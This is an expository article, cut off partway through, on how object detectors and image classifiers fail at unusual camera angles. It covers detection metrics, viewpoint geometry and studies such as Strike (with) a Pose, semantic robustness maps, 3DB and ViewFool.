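# Robustness of object detectors to viewpoint, and their blind spots at unusual camera angles

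## Detector confidence and how a camera's position is described

An object detector is a program that takes in a picture and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry has a box around the object, a label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Traffic cameras, drones and driver-assistance systems use detectors. How well a detector works depends partly on the viewpoint, meaning the camera's position and orientation relative to the object. The same detector can be nearly perfect from one viewpoint and useless from another.

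From across the street, at headlight height, a camera sees a parked car's doors, wheels and windows, and an ordinary detector returns a tight box labelled "car" with a confidence close to 1. A camera on a lamp post, 6 metres above the car and 3.5 metres to one side, looks down at about 60° and sees mostly roof, bonnet and windscreen, so the detector may miss the car. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested such views with a rendered car and YOLOv3, a 2018 detector trained on COCO, the standard collection of labelled everyday photographs. The score (AP50, explained below) was 99.8 out of 100 with the camera 20° above the horizontal, 85.4 at 45° and 45.3 at 60°. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained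 detector consistently labelled a car seen from directly above "cell phone", with the confidence threshold set at 0.9. Both papers designed camouflage to hide vehicles, but these results are for the unaltered car.

### Boxes, thresholds and average precision

A detector proposes many more boxes than needed, most with a confidence near zero, so its operator sets a detection threshold and the system discards every box that scores lower. Common evaluations use thresholds such as 0.3 or 0.5, according to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). The system can therefore miss a car because the detector proposes no box for it or because the box scores below the threshold. An object with no box has no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so anyone who plots confidence against camera angle has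 to assign it a zero.

A confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its boxes at 0.8 are correct. Calibration often fails when the pictures differ from the training data, as with the confident "cell phone" detection. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reviews this problem.

A classifier is a simpler model that gives one label to a whole picture and draws no boxes. It can mislabel an object, but a detector can also miss one among other things in the scene, so results about classifiers do not transfer directly to detectors.

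Scoring a detector requires first deciding which of its boxes are correct. The usual measure is overlap, which is the area shared by the detector's box and a box drawn by a human annotator, divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. Under the 50% rule, which requires an overlap of at least 0.5, the detector's box could be shifted by up to 33 pixels and still count as correct.

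Average precision (AP) then combines missed objects and false detections. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes ranking all boxes by confidence, then going down the list and calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each box. Suppose the test pictures contain four cars and the detector returns five boxes.

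| Box | Confidence | Overlap with a car | Verdict at 50% | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 |
| C | 0.70 | 0 (a rubbish skip) | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.65 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.70 | correct | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the precision used at each recall level is the highest available at that level or any higher one. In this example, it is 1.00 over the first half of the recall axis and 0.80 over the second half, so AP50 = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90. *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020) describes how benchmarks approximate this area by averaging precision at sampled recall points, 11 for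 PASCAL, an older benchmark, and 101 for COCO. Here, those methods give 0.909 and 0.901. The headline COCO score averages AP over this overlap threshold and stricter ones, up to 95%.

Now suppose box E marks the car under the lamp post. A system with its threshold at 0.5 discards E and misses one car in four, yet AP50 is still 0.90. It would stay there even if E's confidence fell to 0.05, because only the order of the boxes matters. If the detector returned no box for that car, AP50 would drop to 0.69. So AP drops when the detector returns no box for a car but may not change when the box's confidence collapses, although a deployed system misses the car in both cases. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that AP is calculated across thresholds, whereas a user has to pick one.

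AP and results at a fixed confidence threshold can rank detectors differently. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), YOLO11n had the highest AP and found 1,465 of 1,511 apples at a threshold of 0.05, but it also returned 920 false boxes. Another detector with a lower AP had a better balance between finding apples and avoiding false boxes at that threshold. For questions about viewpoint, confidence and detection rate at a stated threshold are therefore often more informative than AP.

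### Azimuth, elevation, roll and distance

Four numbers fix a viewpoint. Azimuth is the horizontal angle around the object, with 0° in front of the car and 180° behind it. Elevation is the camera's angle above the object's horizontal plane, from 0° (level) to 90° (directly overhead). Distance runs from the camera to the object's centre. Roll is the rotation of the camera about its own line of sight, which tilts the whole picture. If the car's centre is the origin and the axes point forward, sideways and up, a camera at azimuth *a*, elevation *e* and distance *d* stands at

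(*d* cos *e* cos *a*, *d* cos *e* sin *a*, *d* sin *e*).

All directions with an elevation between 0° and 90° together form the viewing hemisphere.

Azimuth matters less as the camera rises. From directly overhead, changing the azimuth only rotates the car in the image, as rolling the camera would. Liu and colleagues therefore rendered their images at azimuths 18° apart at low elevations and 45° apart at higher ones. The names of the angles vary between fields. Liu and colleagues call elevation the polar angle, drone researchers use camera tilt, with 90° for straight down, and satellite researchers use the off-nadir angle, which is roughly 90° minus elevation.

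These angles depend on the line from the camera to the object, not on where the camera points. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, had to correct for this when placing cars in artificial street scenes. In their example, a car in the middle of the picture appears at 45°. If it is moved to the right without being turned, it appears at 90°. A single wide picture of a street therefore contains many viewpoints.

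An object's shape in a picture depends only on its position relative to the camera. Walking 30° clockwise around a car gives the same view of its surfaces as standing still while a turntable rotates the car 30° anticlockwise. However, walking changes the background, while the turntable keeps the background fixed and changes how light falls on the car. The mismatch is worse for elevation, because a level camera sees a car's roof square-on only if the car is stood on its end, which puts the horizon behind it instead of tarmac. These differences alone can make two tests of the same angle disagree. Experimenters use both methods, sometimes in one paper. Liu and colleagues moved the camera in simulation, but in the laboratory they put a 1:20 model car on a rotating platform in front of a fixed camera.

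### How an average hides a failing angle

Informally, a benchmark score is an average over the viewpoints that the dataset happens to contain:

score ≈ sum over viewpoints of (share of test pictures from that viewpoint) × (performance at that viewpoint).

An overall score can hide a blind spot at rare camera angles. The following example uses the detection rate as a rough substitute for AP, which ranks the boxes from all pictures in one list. A hypothetical test set has 1,000 pictures with one car in each, 980 taken from near the ground and 20 from overhead. A detector that finds 90% of the cars in the ground-level pictures and none in the overhead ones has an overall detection rate of 88.2%, against 90% for a detector that finds 90% from both positions. If a new version of the first detector finds 92% of the cars at ground level and still none from overhead, it scores 90.2% and overtakes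 the detector without the blind spot.

Real measurements behave the same way. The unaltered car in Liang and colleagues' test averaged 90.2 over eight elevations, which gives no hint of the 45.3 at 60°. That low score pulls the average down as much as it does only because 60° makes up an eighth of the test. If it made up 2%, with the other seven elevations sharing the rest equally, the average would be 95.6.

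Standard datasets were not designed to sample the whole hemisphere of camera positions. COCO's photographs came from Flickr searches, which *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes as biased sampling from all the photographs people take, and people take most photographs while standing. Elevated roadside views, with their strong perspective, are underrepresented in such data. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) reports that YOLO26, a recent detector, placed boxes less accurately on roadside footage when trained on COCO alone than after further training on real roadside images. Some test sets also exclude hard angles deliberately. Liu and colleagues left out everything above 45° because the detectors did so badly there that an attack would have shown little.

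An overhead view is not necessarily hard for a detector. On the drone dataset in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), detectors designed for aerial images did better when the camera pointed straight down than at a 30° tilt.

A detector with a high average score can still perform poorly in its weakest cases. Boreiko and colleagues generated 1,200 scenes with two cars each and measured how far the best "car" box fell short of full confidence. YOLOv5x6 scored higher on COCO than a version of Faster R-CNN (54.1 against 46.7), but its confidence shortfall was nearly three times as large (31.5% against 11.2%).

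### Other reasons for a miss

In this field, a blind spot is a connected range of viewpoints from which the object is in the picture but the detector misses it or scores it below the threshold. The phrase can also mean an area that a sensor cannot see, like the area that no mirror shows a driver. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) calculates this area for a roadside LiDAR, a laser scanner whose beams reach at most 24.85° below the horizontal. From a height of 2.5 metres, the scanner receives nothing from the ground within 5.4 metres of its base (2.5 / tan 24.85°). The same geometry applies to a camera with a limited field of view, and no change to the detector can help, because the object is not in the image.

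Occlusion can also cause a low confidence score. In one pair of scenes by Boreiko and colleagues, a small detector, YOLOv5n, gave a partly hidden blue car a score of 32%. The score fell to 0% when slightly more of the car was hidden. The detector may easily find the car from the same viewpoint when nothing blocks it.

An object's size in the picture is the cause of missed detections most easily confused with viewpoint, because raising a camera on a pole changes its elevation and usually its distance from the object. In the simulations of *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), detection worked best with the camera 1.5 metres up and pointing steeply down, and got worse above 5 metres as people and bicycles shrank in the picture. Moving the camera closer does not always help. Averaged over all angles, the unaltered car of Liang and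 colleagues scored 60.4 from 5 metres and 90.5 from 7.5 metres. Showing that viewpoint caused a miss requires changing only the angle while keeping the object whole and about the same size in the picture.

### Viewpoint compared with blur, noise and weather

Most robustness tests for detectors vary image quality. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) established this approach with 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five levels of severity. Faster R-CNN's COCO score fell from 36.3 on clean images to an average of 18.2 on corrupted ones. The paper mentions uncommon object poses as a separate example of networks failing outside their training data, but leaves them out of the benchmark. Recent suites are larger but still vary image quality. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*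 (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) combines 59 degradations, including compression and camera faults.

Testing a detector from a new viewpoint requires new photographs or a 3D model, because no filter can turn a photograph of a car's side into one of its roof. Fog and blur are easier to test because a program can add them to an existing photograph, and the annotator's boxes usually remain valid. Novel view synthesis software builds a 3D model of a scene or object from a set of photographs, then renders images from positions where nobody took a picture.

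Viewpoint can matter as much as weather. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the unaltered car's average score stayed between 79 (fog) and 94 (rain) across five weather and lighting conditions, while changing elevation alone moved it between 45 and almost 100. A bad viewpoint may also be harder for the system to notice. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn that detectors can fail silently on degraded images, and that an empty list of detections is no evidence that the scene is empty. They propose a monitor that measures how far an image departs from clean ones, but it would presumably not flag a sharp, well-lit photograph taken from an unfamiliar angle.

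### Adapting older detectors to a known camera

Object detectors had trouble with viewpoint even before deep learning. Engineers could collect training pictures from every angle they expected, use a 3D model of the object, or warp each candidate image patch to look as if a level camera had taken it. *Viewpoint Adaptation for Rigid Object Detection* (Wang, Morton and colleagues, 2017) describes a less demanding method for two detectors of the older type. The simpler of the two detectors divides an image patch into cells, counts the edges running in each direction in each cell, multiplies the counts by learned weights and adds up the results.

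Wang and colleagues treat a person as a flat cut-out standing upright on the ground. If the camera's pose is known, a 3 × 3 matrix relates each point on the cut-out in the tilted view to the matching point in a level view. They use this matrix to derive a larger one, *G*, which converts the tilted view's edge counts *x* into approximately those a level camera would have recorded. The detector's score is *w*ᵀ(*Gx*), where *w* is the vector of weights learned from level pictures. This equals (*G*ᵀ*w*)ᵀ*x*, so one can convert the weights once, in advance, and leave the image unchanged. The detector needs no training pictures from the new viewpoint.

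On surveillance video with strong perspective, the adapted detector missed fewer people than the original and processed 11.8 frames per second, whereas warping every patch took about 15 seconds per frame. Where the perspective was mild, the gains were smaller, and at some settings adaptation made detection worse. Wang and colleagues also rendered 68 human figures from elevations of 0°, 22.5° and 45°. A level-view detector adapted to the 45° pictures beat the unadapted one even when they overestimated the elevation by up to 18°.

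The method's main weakness is that it treats the object as a flat, upright cut-out. This approximation gets worse as the camera rises, and from directly overhead the cut-out shrinks to a line, which leaves nothing to convert. The shortcut of rewriting the weights also works only for a detector that computes a weighted sum of its features. Wang and colleagues left convolutional neural networks, which were already replacing these detectors, to future work.

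## 2018 to 2021: rendered objects and the first viewpoint maps

By 2018 neural networks had replaced the older detectors, but it was unclear which angles they could recognise an object from. A computer can render a 3D model of an object from any position, so researchers can change the angle and keep everything else the same. Three research groups used this method between 2018 and 2021. They mostly tested image classifiers, and only the first group published figures for a detector.

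### Thirty objects in random poses

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 textured 3D models and kept the 30 best. Most were vehicles, such as a school bus, a cab and a fire engine. The others were things found near roads, including a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. Each belonged to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train classifiers. The main classifier in the study was Google's Inception-v3, which labels about 77% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

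The camera stayed still and the object moved. Six numbers describe the object's pose. Three set its position: sideways, up or down, and in depth, which determines how large it looks. The other three are rotations: yaw, a turn about the vertical axis, and pitch and roll, which tilt the object about the two horizontal axes. The program rotates the object first and then shifts it. A point *v* on the model's surface ends up at

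*T* + *R*(yaw) *R*(pitch) *R*(roll) *v*,

where each *R* is a 3 × 3 rotation matrix and *T* is the shift. For an upright object facing the camera, yaw corresponds to azimuth and pitch to elevation, though this breaks down once several rotations combine.

The random search sampled each rotation angle uniformly from the full circle and the depth uniformly from a fixed range. The object's centre could lie anywhere in the frame. The program rendered the object on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour and recorded the classifier's prediction. It did this for a million random poses per object at each of three lighting levels.

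For the median object, the classifier gave the right label in 3.09% of poses. A few easy objects raise the mean to 7.1%. The rate was 0.29% for a jeep, 3.48% for the school bus, 26.32% for a street sign and 49.88% for the umbrella. Correct answers clustered at particular rotations and short distances, whereas confident errors (scores of 0.7 or more) occurred about equally often at every angle and distance. The wrong labels covered 990 of the 1,000 categories. The classifier labeled the school bus a "punching bag" in one pose and the motor scooter a "parachute" in another, both with a confidence that rounds to 1. Alcorn and colleagues call such poses adversarial, although they found them by search and did not alter the objects.

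### How small a turn causes a failure

In a second experiment, the researchers took 100 poses of each object that the classifier had labelled correctly, then redrew one of the six numbers 100 times while holding the other five fixed. They recorded how often the label became wrong and the smallest change that made it wrong. The table gives the medians across objects.

| What changed | Share of redrawn poses that failed | Smallest change that caused a failure |
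|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's box area |
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Turns of 8° to 10° are small, but the sampling was fine enough to measure them, since with 100 draws around a circle the nearest one lies on average about 2° from the starting angle. However, the starting poses came from the random search, so many of them were probably near the edge of a small range of recognised poses. A bus seen clearly from the front may well still be recognised after a larger turn.

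Alcorn and colleagues also plotted the classifier's predictions over a grid of pitch and roll, with the other four pose parameters fixed. This was an early viewpoint map, although its axes are not azimuth and elevation. The recognised poses formed small, separate regions, and at 83% of the sampled poses the classifier misclassified every one of the 15 four-wheeled vehicles.

### Random search against gradient search

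When a classifier fails on nearly every pose, random sampling finds failures easily. It is harder to find a pose that produces a particular wrong label, such as "snowplow" for a school bus. Alcorn and colleagues compared search methods on this task, using the 50 most common wrong labels for each object as targets.

Their gradient search starts from a promising random pose and improves it in 100 small steps. To choose a direction, the program moves one parameter *w* slightly up and slightly down, renders both versions and estimates the slope:

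slope ≈ [*L*(*w* + *h*/2) − *L*(*w* − *h*/2)] / *h*, with *h* = 0.001.

*L* is a loss that falls as the score for the target label rises. The program does the same for every parameter and then changes them all slightly to reduce *L*. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine because 359° and 1° are close as angles but far apart as numbers. This turns six parameters into nine.

Gradient search reached the target label in 92% of trials and gave it an average score of 0.41, against 78% and 0.29 for a random search concentrated on the most promising distances. The comparison somewhat favors gradient search, because each method had 100 steps, but estimating nine slopes takes 18 renders and a random draw takes only one.

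A third method used a differentiable renderer, a program that can directly calculate how the picture changes with the pose. These calculated gradients were noisy, and the method succeeded in only 32% of trials, though it should have been the most efficient of the three. Its setup differed slightly from that of the other two, so the success rates are not strictly comparable.

### Why 3% is not an error rate for ordinary use

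The same classifier recognised the same 30 objects 83.2% of the time in ordinary views, with each object upright, level with the camera and turned in steps of 30° at three distances. Most of the gap between 83% and 3% presumably comes from the choice of poses.

The random search gave every combination of angles equal weight. In about half the draws, the camera looks at the object from below, which for a vehicle on a road is outside the viewing hemisphere. Few of the other draws show the object upright, because pitch and roll must both be within about 15° of zero or both within 15° of a half-turn. Two half-turns together leave the object upright but facing the other way. The chance of an upright view is 2 × (30/360)², or about 1.4%. A classifier that recognised only upright objects could therefore score just a few percent.

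Distance matters too. Alcorn and colleagues built a version of the experiment for the differentiable renderer and matched it closely to the main one. In this version, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera, so the same bus could be 15 times as wide in one picture as in another. Only the object's centre had to stay in the frame, so a nearby object could also extend past the edges.

Even so, the sampling does not fully explain the low score. If every correct answer came from the half of the draws in which the camera looks from above, accuracy in that half would still be only about 6% for the median object. The researchers also ran the random search on five balls, which look much the same from every side. The classifier mislabelled three footballs in only 4% to 5% of poses. It mislabelled a volleyball and a table-tennis ball in nearly half, but often with a reasonable alternative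 such as "golf ball". The balls had the same plain background and range of distances as the vehicles, so those conditions alone cannot explain a score of 3%. However, a football's bold pattern may remain clearer at small sizes than a jeep's details.

The 3.09% is therefore the share of all possible poses that the classifier recognises. Estimating an error rate for a traffic camera or a car's camera would require weighting each pose by how often it appears in that camera's images, which the study did not attempt.

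### Whether the renders were realistic enough

A classifier might fail on a render because the render looks artificial. Alcorn and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including the test on ordinary views, where the classifier scored 83.2%. That score shows that the 3D models were recognisable, but they rendered the test images with the differentiable renderer on a white background, so these images differ from those in the random search.

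They also compared renders with photographs directly by replacing the real object in each of 56 photographs with a render of the matching 3D model, in the same pose and against the same background. The classifier's top label was the same for the photograph and the render in 71.43% of pairs.

The researchers also checked whether real failures could be reproduced in simulation. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each object, and posed their 3D models to match. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, 98.3% of the renders also failed, but about 97% of random renders failed too, which weakens this as evidence that the simulation reproduces real failures. Where the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the classifier labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, so in these cases the 3D models were easier to recognise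 than the real objects.

The most direct check used videos instead of renderings, showing a real mobile phone, pair of jeans, street sign and umbrella from many sides. Inception-v3 recognised all four in ordinary views but mislabelled them with high confidence from strange angles. This shows that the failures occur with real objects, but not how often.

### Failing poses carried over to a detector

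Alcorn and colleagues tested whether other networks shared Inception-v3's failures, using 1,350 poses of each object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. Two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, mislabelled 99.9% and 99.4% of these poses. The AlexNet result, at least, is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects in another experiment.

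The more informative test ran YOLOv3, the detector trained on COCO, on the 13 objects that have a matching COCO label and that it detected well in ordinary views. The test used a detection threshold of 0.5 and checked only the label, not how well the box fitted the object. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that the classifier had misclassified. The table shows its accuracy on seven of the objects and the average for all 13.

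| Object | Ordinary views | Random poses that the classifier got right | Random poses that the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 100% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Moving van | 100% | 80.0% | 1.1% |
| Police van | 100% | 83.3% | 4.1% |
| Motor scooter | 100% | 60.0% | 28.4% |
| German shepherd | 88.9% | 93.3% | 30.1% |
| Umbrella | 97.2% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| Jeans (COCO label "person") | 100% | 96.7% | 69.9% |
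| Average of all 13 objects | 93.8% | 81.0% | 24.5% |

YOLOv3's results varied widely by object. It recognised the school bus in 4 of the 1,350 poses on which the classifier had failed, but the umbrella in about two-thirds of such poses. Its 75.5% failure rate covers only poses that a classifier had already got wrong with high confidence. It also failed on 19% of the poses that the classifier had got right (middle column). The clearest sign that the two networks share weaknesses is that YOLOv3 recognised 81.0% of the poses the classifier got right but 24.5% of those it got wrong.

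### Training on the failing poses

To see whether training on the failing poses would help, Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 failing renders of each of the 30 objects. They tested it on new random poses of those objects and of seven other 3D models from the same categories, such as a second school bus.

The error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on the 30 objects in the training set, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on the seven new ones. The network had learned to recognise particular objects from all sides, but little of this transferred to other objects of the same kind. High-confidence errors on the new objects did fall, from 48.2% to 33.3%.

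The experiment tested the remedy under difficult conditions. Each category had only one 3D model, so the network could learn details peculiar to that model. The added pictures also shared the same grey background, which the network could have used to tell them from ordinary photographs. The researchers suspected that many more 3D objects would help, but no public collection had enough models of sufficient quality. A 2022 method called ViewFool searches for the viewpoints at which a network performs worst, and in 2023 researchers returned to the idea of training against such viewpoints.

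### Maps of the score over azimuth and elevation

The random search produced a percentage and a long list of failing poses, with angle, size and position all varying together. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, kept the object centred and changed only azimuth and elevation. They treated the classifier's score as a function of the viewpoint:

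*f*(*u*) = *C*(*R*(*S*, *u*)).

Here *u* is the pair of angles, *S* is a 3D shape, *R* is the renderer and *C* is the classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the shape's correct label. They call a plot of *f* over both angles a semantic map because its axes are properties a person would use to describe the scene rather than pixel values. The same method works for a detector if *C* is the confidence of its best correct box.

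The maps covered 100 shapes from ten categories, including chairs and cups, and four classifiers. Azimuth covered the full circle and elevation ran from −10° to 90°. Each map used about 4,000 renders, roughly one every 3°. Small camera movements could change the score abruptly. Inception-v3's score for "teapot" fell from 100% to almost zero when the camera moved a short way around a teapot. People in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

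To describe such maps precisely, Hamdi and Ghanem defined a robust region as a box in the space of angles, with lower bounds *a* and upper bounds *b*. The box must contain a chosen starting viewpoint, and the scores inside it must satisfy

mean of *f* ≥ 1 − ε₁ and variance of *f* ≤ ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers. If ε₁ is 0.1, the average score must be at least 0.9. The limit on variance excludes boxes in which a high average conceals a sharp drop.

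An adversarial region is a box around a starting viewpoint in which the mean of *f* is at most ε₁, again with the object unaltered. The paper's formula also requires a variance of *at least* ε₂, which appears to be a slip. Hamdi and Ghanem state that adversarial regions can be found by searching for robust regions of 1 − *f*. Since *f* and 1 − *f* have the same variance, ε₂ should be an upper limit for adversarial regions too. Otherwise, a box in which the classifier scored zero everywhere would not qualify.

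### Growing a region from one viewpoint

A full map is feasible for two angles, but the number of renders rises steeply when distance, roll or lighting are added. With *N* samples along each of *n* axes, a map needs *N*ⁿ renders, so 180 samples per axis means 32,400 renders for two parameters and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ for eight. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore start from a single viewpoint and expand a region around it, using scores only at the corners of that region and of a slightly larger one.

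In one dimension, the region is an interval from *a* to *b*. The larger interval runs from *A* to *B* and adds a thin strip on each side, with a width of α/2 times that of the interval. The simplest version of the method minimises

*L* = (total score in the two strips) − (total score inside).

*L* is low when the scores are high inside the interval and low just outside it. Following the slope of *L* downhill gives a rule for each edge:

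- *a* moves down by η × [2*f*(*a*) − (1 + α/2)*f*(*A*) − (α/2)*f*(*B*)]
- *b* moves up by η × [2*f*(*b*) − (1 + α/2)*f*(*B*) − (α/2)*f*(*A*)]

The number η sets the step size. For example, suppose a classifier gives a car a score of 0.9 at every azimuth from 20° to 80° and 0 everywhere else. The example starts with the interval from 49° to 51° and uses the paper's settings, α = 0.05 and η = 0.1.

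At first, all four scores in the rule are 0.9, so each edge moves outwards by 0.1 × (1.8 − 0.9225 − 0.0225) = 0.0855° per step. After 323 steps the interval runs from 21.4° to 78.6°, and the outer points *A* and *B* have just passed 20° and 80°. Their scores drop to 0, so the edges speed up to 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18° per step. Eight steps later the edges cross into the failing area. All the scores in the rule are now 0, and the interval stops at 19.9° to 80.1°. *L* has fallen from −1.71 to −54.

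The rule stops this cleanly only if the score drops to zero. If the invented classifier scored 0.1 outside the good range, each edge would move about 4° further by the 800th step, where the paper's runs end. The rule also never checks the two limits in the definition of a robust region. With two angles, the method checks only the corners of the two rectangles, so it can miss an area in the middle where the classifier fails.

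The method also saves no renders when only azimuth and elevation vary. Each step then takes 8 renders, so 800 steps take 6,400 for every starting viewpoint, more than the full map needs. It does save renders when more parameters vary. With eight parameters, it needs about 410,000 renders per starting viewpoint, which is still practical.

### Failing pockets in a confident classifier

In the maps, Inception-v3 gave very high scores over wide ranges of angles, but the score collapsed in pockets inside those ranges. Hamdi and Ghanem call these pockets "semantic traps" and found them more pronounced for complex shapes such as a chair than for a cup. A tester who tries only a few angles could get high scores on both sides of a trap and wrongly assume that the angles between them are safe.

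To compare networks, the researchers calculated a robustness volume ratio, the average size of the robust regions found divided by the size of the whole map. They used four fixed starting viewpoints and averaged the results of three versions of the region finder. One version penalises wide regions, and another uses the slope of the classifier's score.

| Classifier | Robustness volume ratio | Error on ImageNet photographs |
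|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

Inception-v3 made the fewest errors on ImageNet but had the lowest ratio, less than half that of ResNet50, so accuracy on a standard benchmark evidently does not guarantee robustness to viewpoint. However, four networks are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the ratio rises with accuracy among the other three.

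Shape selection may also have favoured ResNet50, because Hamdi and Ghanem kept a shape only if a ResNet's average score over the map reached 0.1 and applied no such test with Inception-v3. The ratio is also a share of the flat map rather than of all viewing directions, so it gives too much weight to overhead views. A 3° by 3° cell at an elevation of 60° covers only half as much of the viewing hemisphere as one at the horizon, because the circles of equal elevation shrink towards the top.

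### 3DB: a general tool, checked against photographs

Both groups had to write their own software for their experiments. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), from MIT and Microsoft Research, is a general tool for such tests. A user supplies a 3D object and its surroundings, then chooses what to vary: rotation, position, zoom, lighting, background, surface texture or objects standing in front. The graphics program Blender renders the scenes, with settings taken from a regular grid or chosen at random, and 3DB runs a vision model on each image and logs the result. Rendering a complex room realistically takes about 15 seconds per image, so the tool spreads the work over many processors. 3DB can test detectors, but the published experiments all used ResNet-18, a classifier that labels 69.8% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly.

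In one of these experiments, Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings and found that the classifier did best against simple ones, such as skies and fields, and worst in cluttered interiors and cities. If other objects behave like the mug, the plain background in *Strike (with) a Pose* made that test easier. Varying background and size together also revealed an interaction that varying only one of them would not have shown. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed at that size in front of one mountain scene.

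Rotation mattered least for symmetric objects such as a tennis ball, which agrees with the earlier results for balls, and most for irregular ones such as a drill. To find which sides of an object cause errors, 3DB calculates how often the classifier was right in the renders where each point on the object's surface is visible. Blender provides the data for this by recording which point each pixel shows. Plotting these rates on the 3D model produces a heatmap, with red for high accuracy and blue for low. Unlike a map over azimuth and elevation, the heatmap links failures to parts of the object.

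The mug's heatmap showed lower accuracy when the inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ImageNet's mugs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on it. They rendered the mug from above the rim with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. Part of the apparent viewpoint problem was therefore due to the contents visible from those angles. These results call for some caution, because even in an easy pose on a white background the classifier recognised this mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs.

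The researchers then tested the simulation against reality. They furnished a studio, built a matching 3D model of the room and collected real objects for which they had 3D models. For each object, they chose five simulated scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. A phone app overlaid the render on the live camera view so they could align the real object before photographing it.

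In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. With equal numbers of successes and failures, a simulation unrelated to reality would have agreed about half the time, so 85% is good evidence that the failures were mostly real. It is stronger evidence than the 98.3% in *Strike (with) a Pose*, where almost any unusual render would have failed. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, perhaps because their reflections are hard to reproduce. The test covered only one classifier in one room. Position and orientation varied together, so there is no separate figure for viewpoint.

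In the 2022 conference version, Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs high-quality 3D models and that they mostly studied one object against a background, which is far simpler than a street. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers use short Python scripts or a language-model agent to fill detailed indoor and outdoor scenes with objects, place the camera at uncommon viewpoints and obtain exact labels automatically. Its developers also used it to run a learned search over a sphere of camera positions, which found viewpoints where Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects without naming them, outlines the target badly.

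## 2022 to 2023: searching for the worst viewpoints and training against them

The early experiments found failing poses one at a time, each an exact setting of a 3D model. These failures may not recur with a real object. Nobody can place a camera at exactly the calculated position, and a failure that depends on a precise angle may disappear when the camera is a few degrees off. Renders also never quite match photographs, so a search for the single worst image may find one that fails only because of a rendering flaw. Searching for a range of bad viewpoints eases both problems, because a slightly misplaced camera is still inside the range and a rendering flaw is unlikely to cause wrong labels throughout it.

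*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to search for viewpoints where a model fails, which it describes as a probability distribution over camera positions. It works from photographs, so a tester needs no ready-made 3D model. All the results for ViewFool and for VIAT, the training method that grew out of it, are for image classifiers, not detectors. Both methods leave the objects unaltered, unlike *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), where an attacker changes the object's surface.

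### Building a 3D model from 100 pictures

ViewFool starts with about 100 pictures of an object from different sides. It uses them to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. The density is near zero in empty air and high at the object's surface. To render a pixel, the program follows the line of sight through that pixel, samples points along it and adds up their colours:

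pixel colour = sum over points *i* of *Tᵢ* × *αᵢ* × *cᵢ*.

Here *cᵢ* is the colour at point *i*, *αᵢ* is the opacity of the short stretch around it, and *Tᵢ* is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. A point behind a solid surface has a *T* near zero and adds almost nothing. Training adjusts the network until the rendered pixels match the original pictures.

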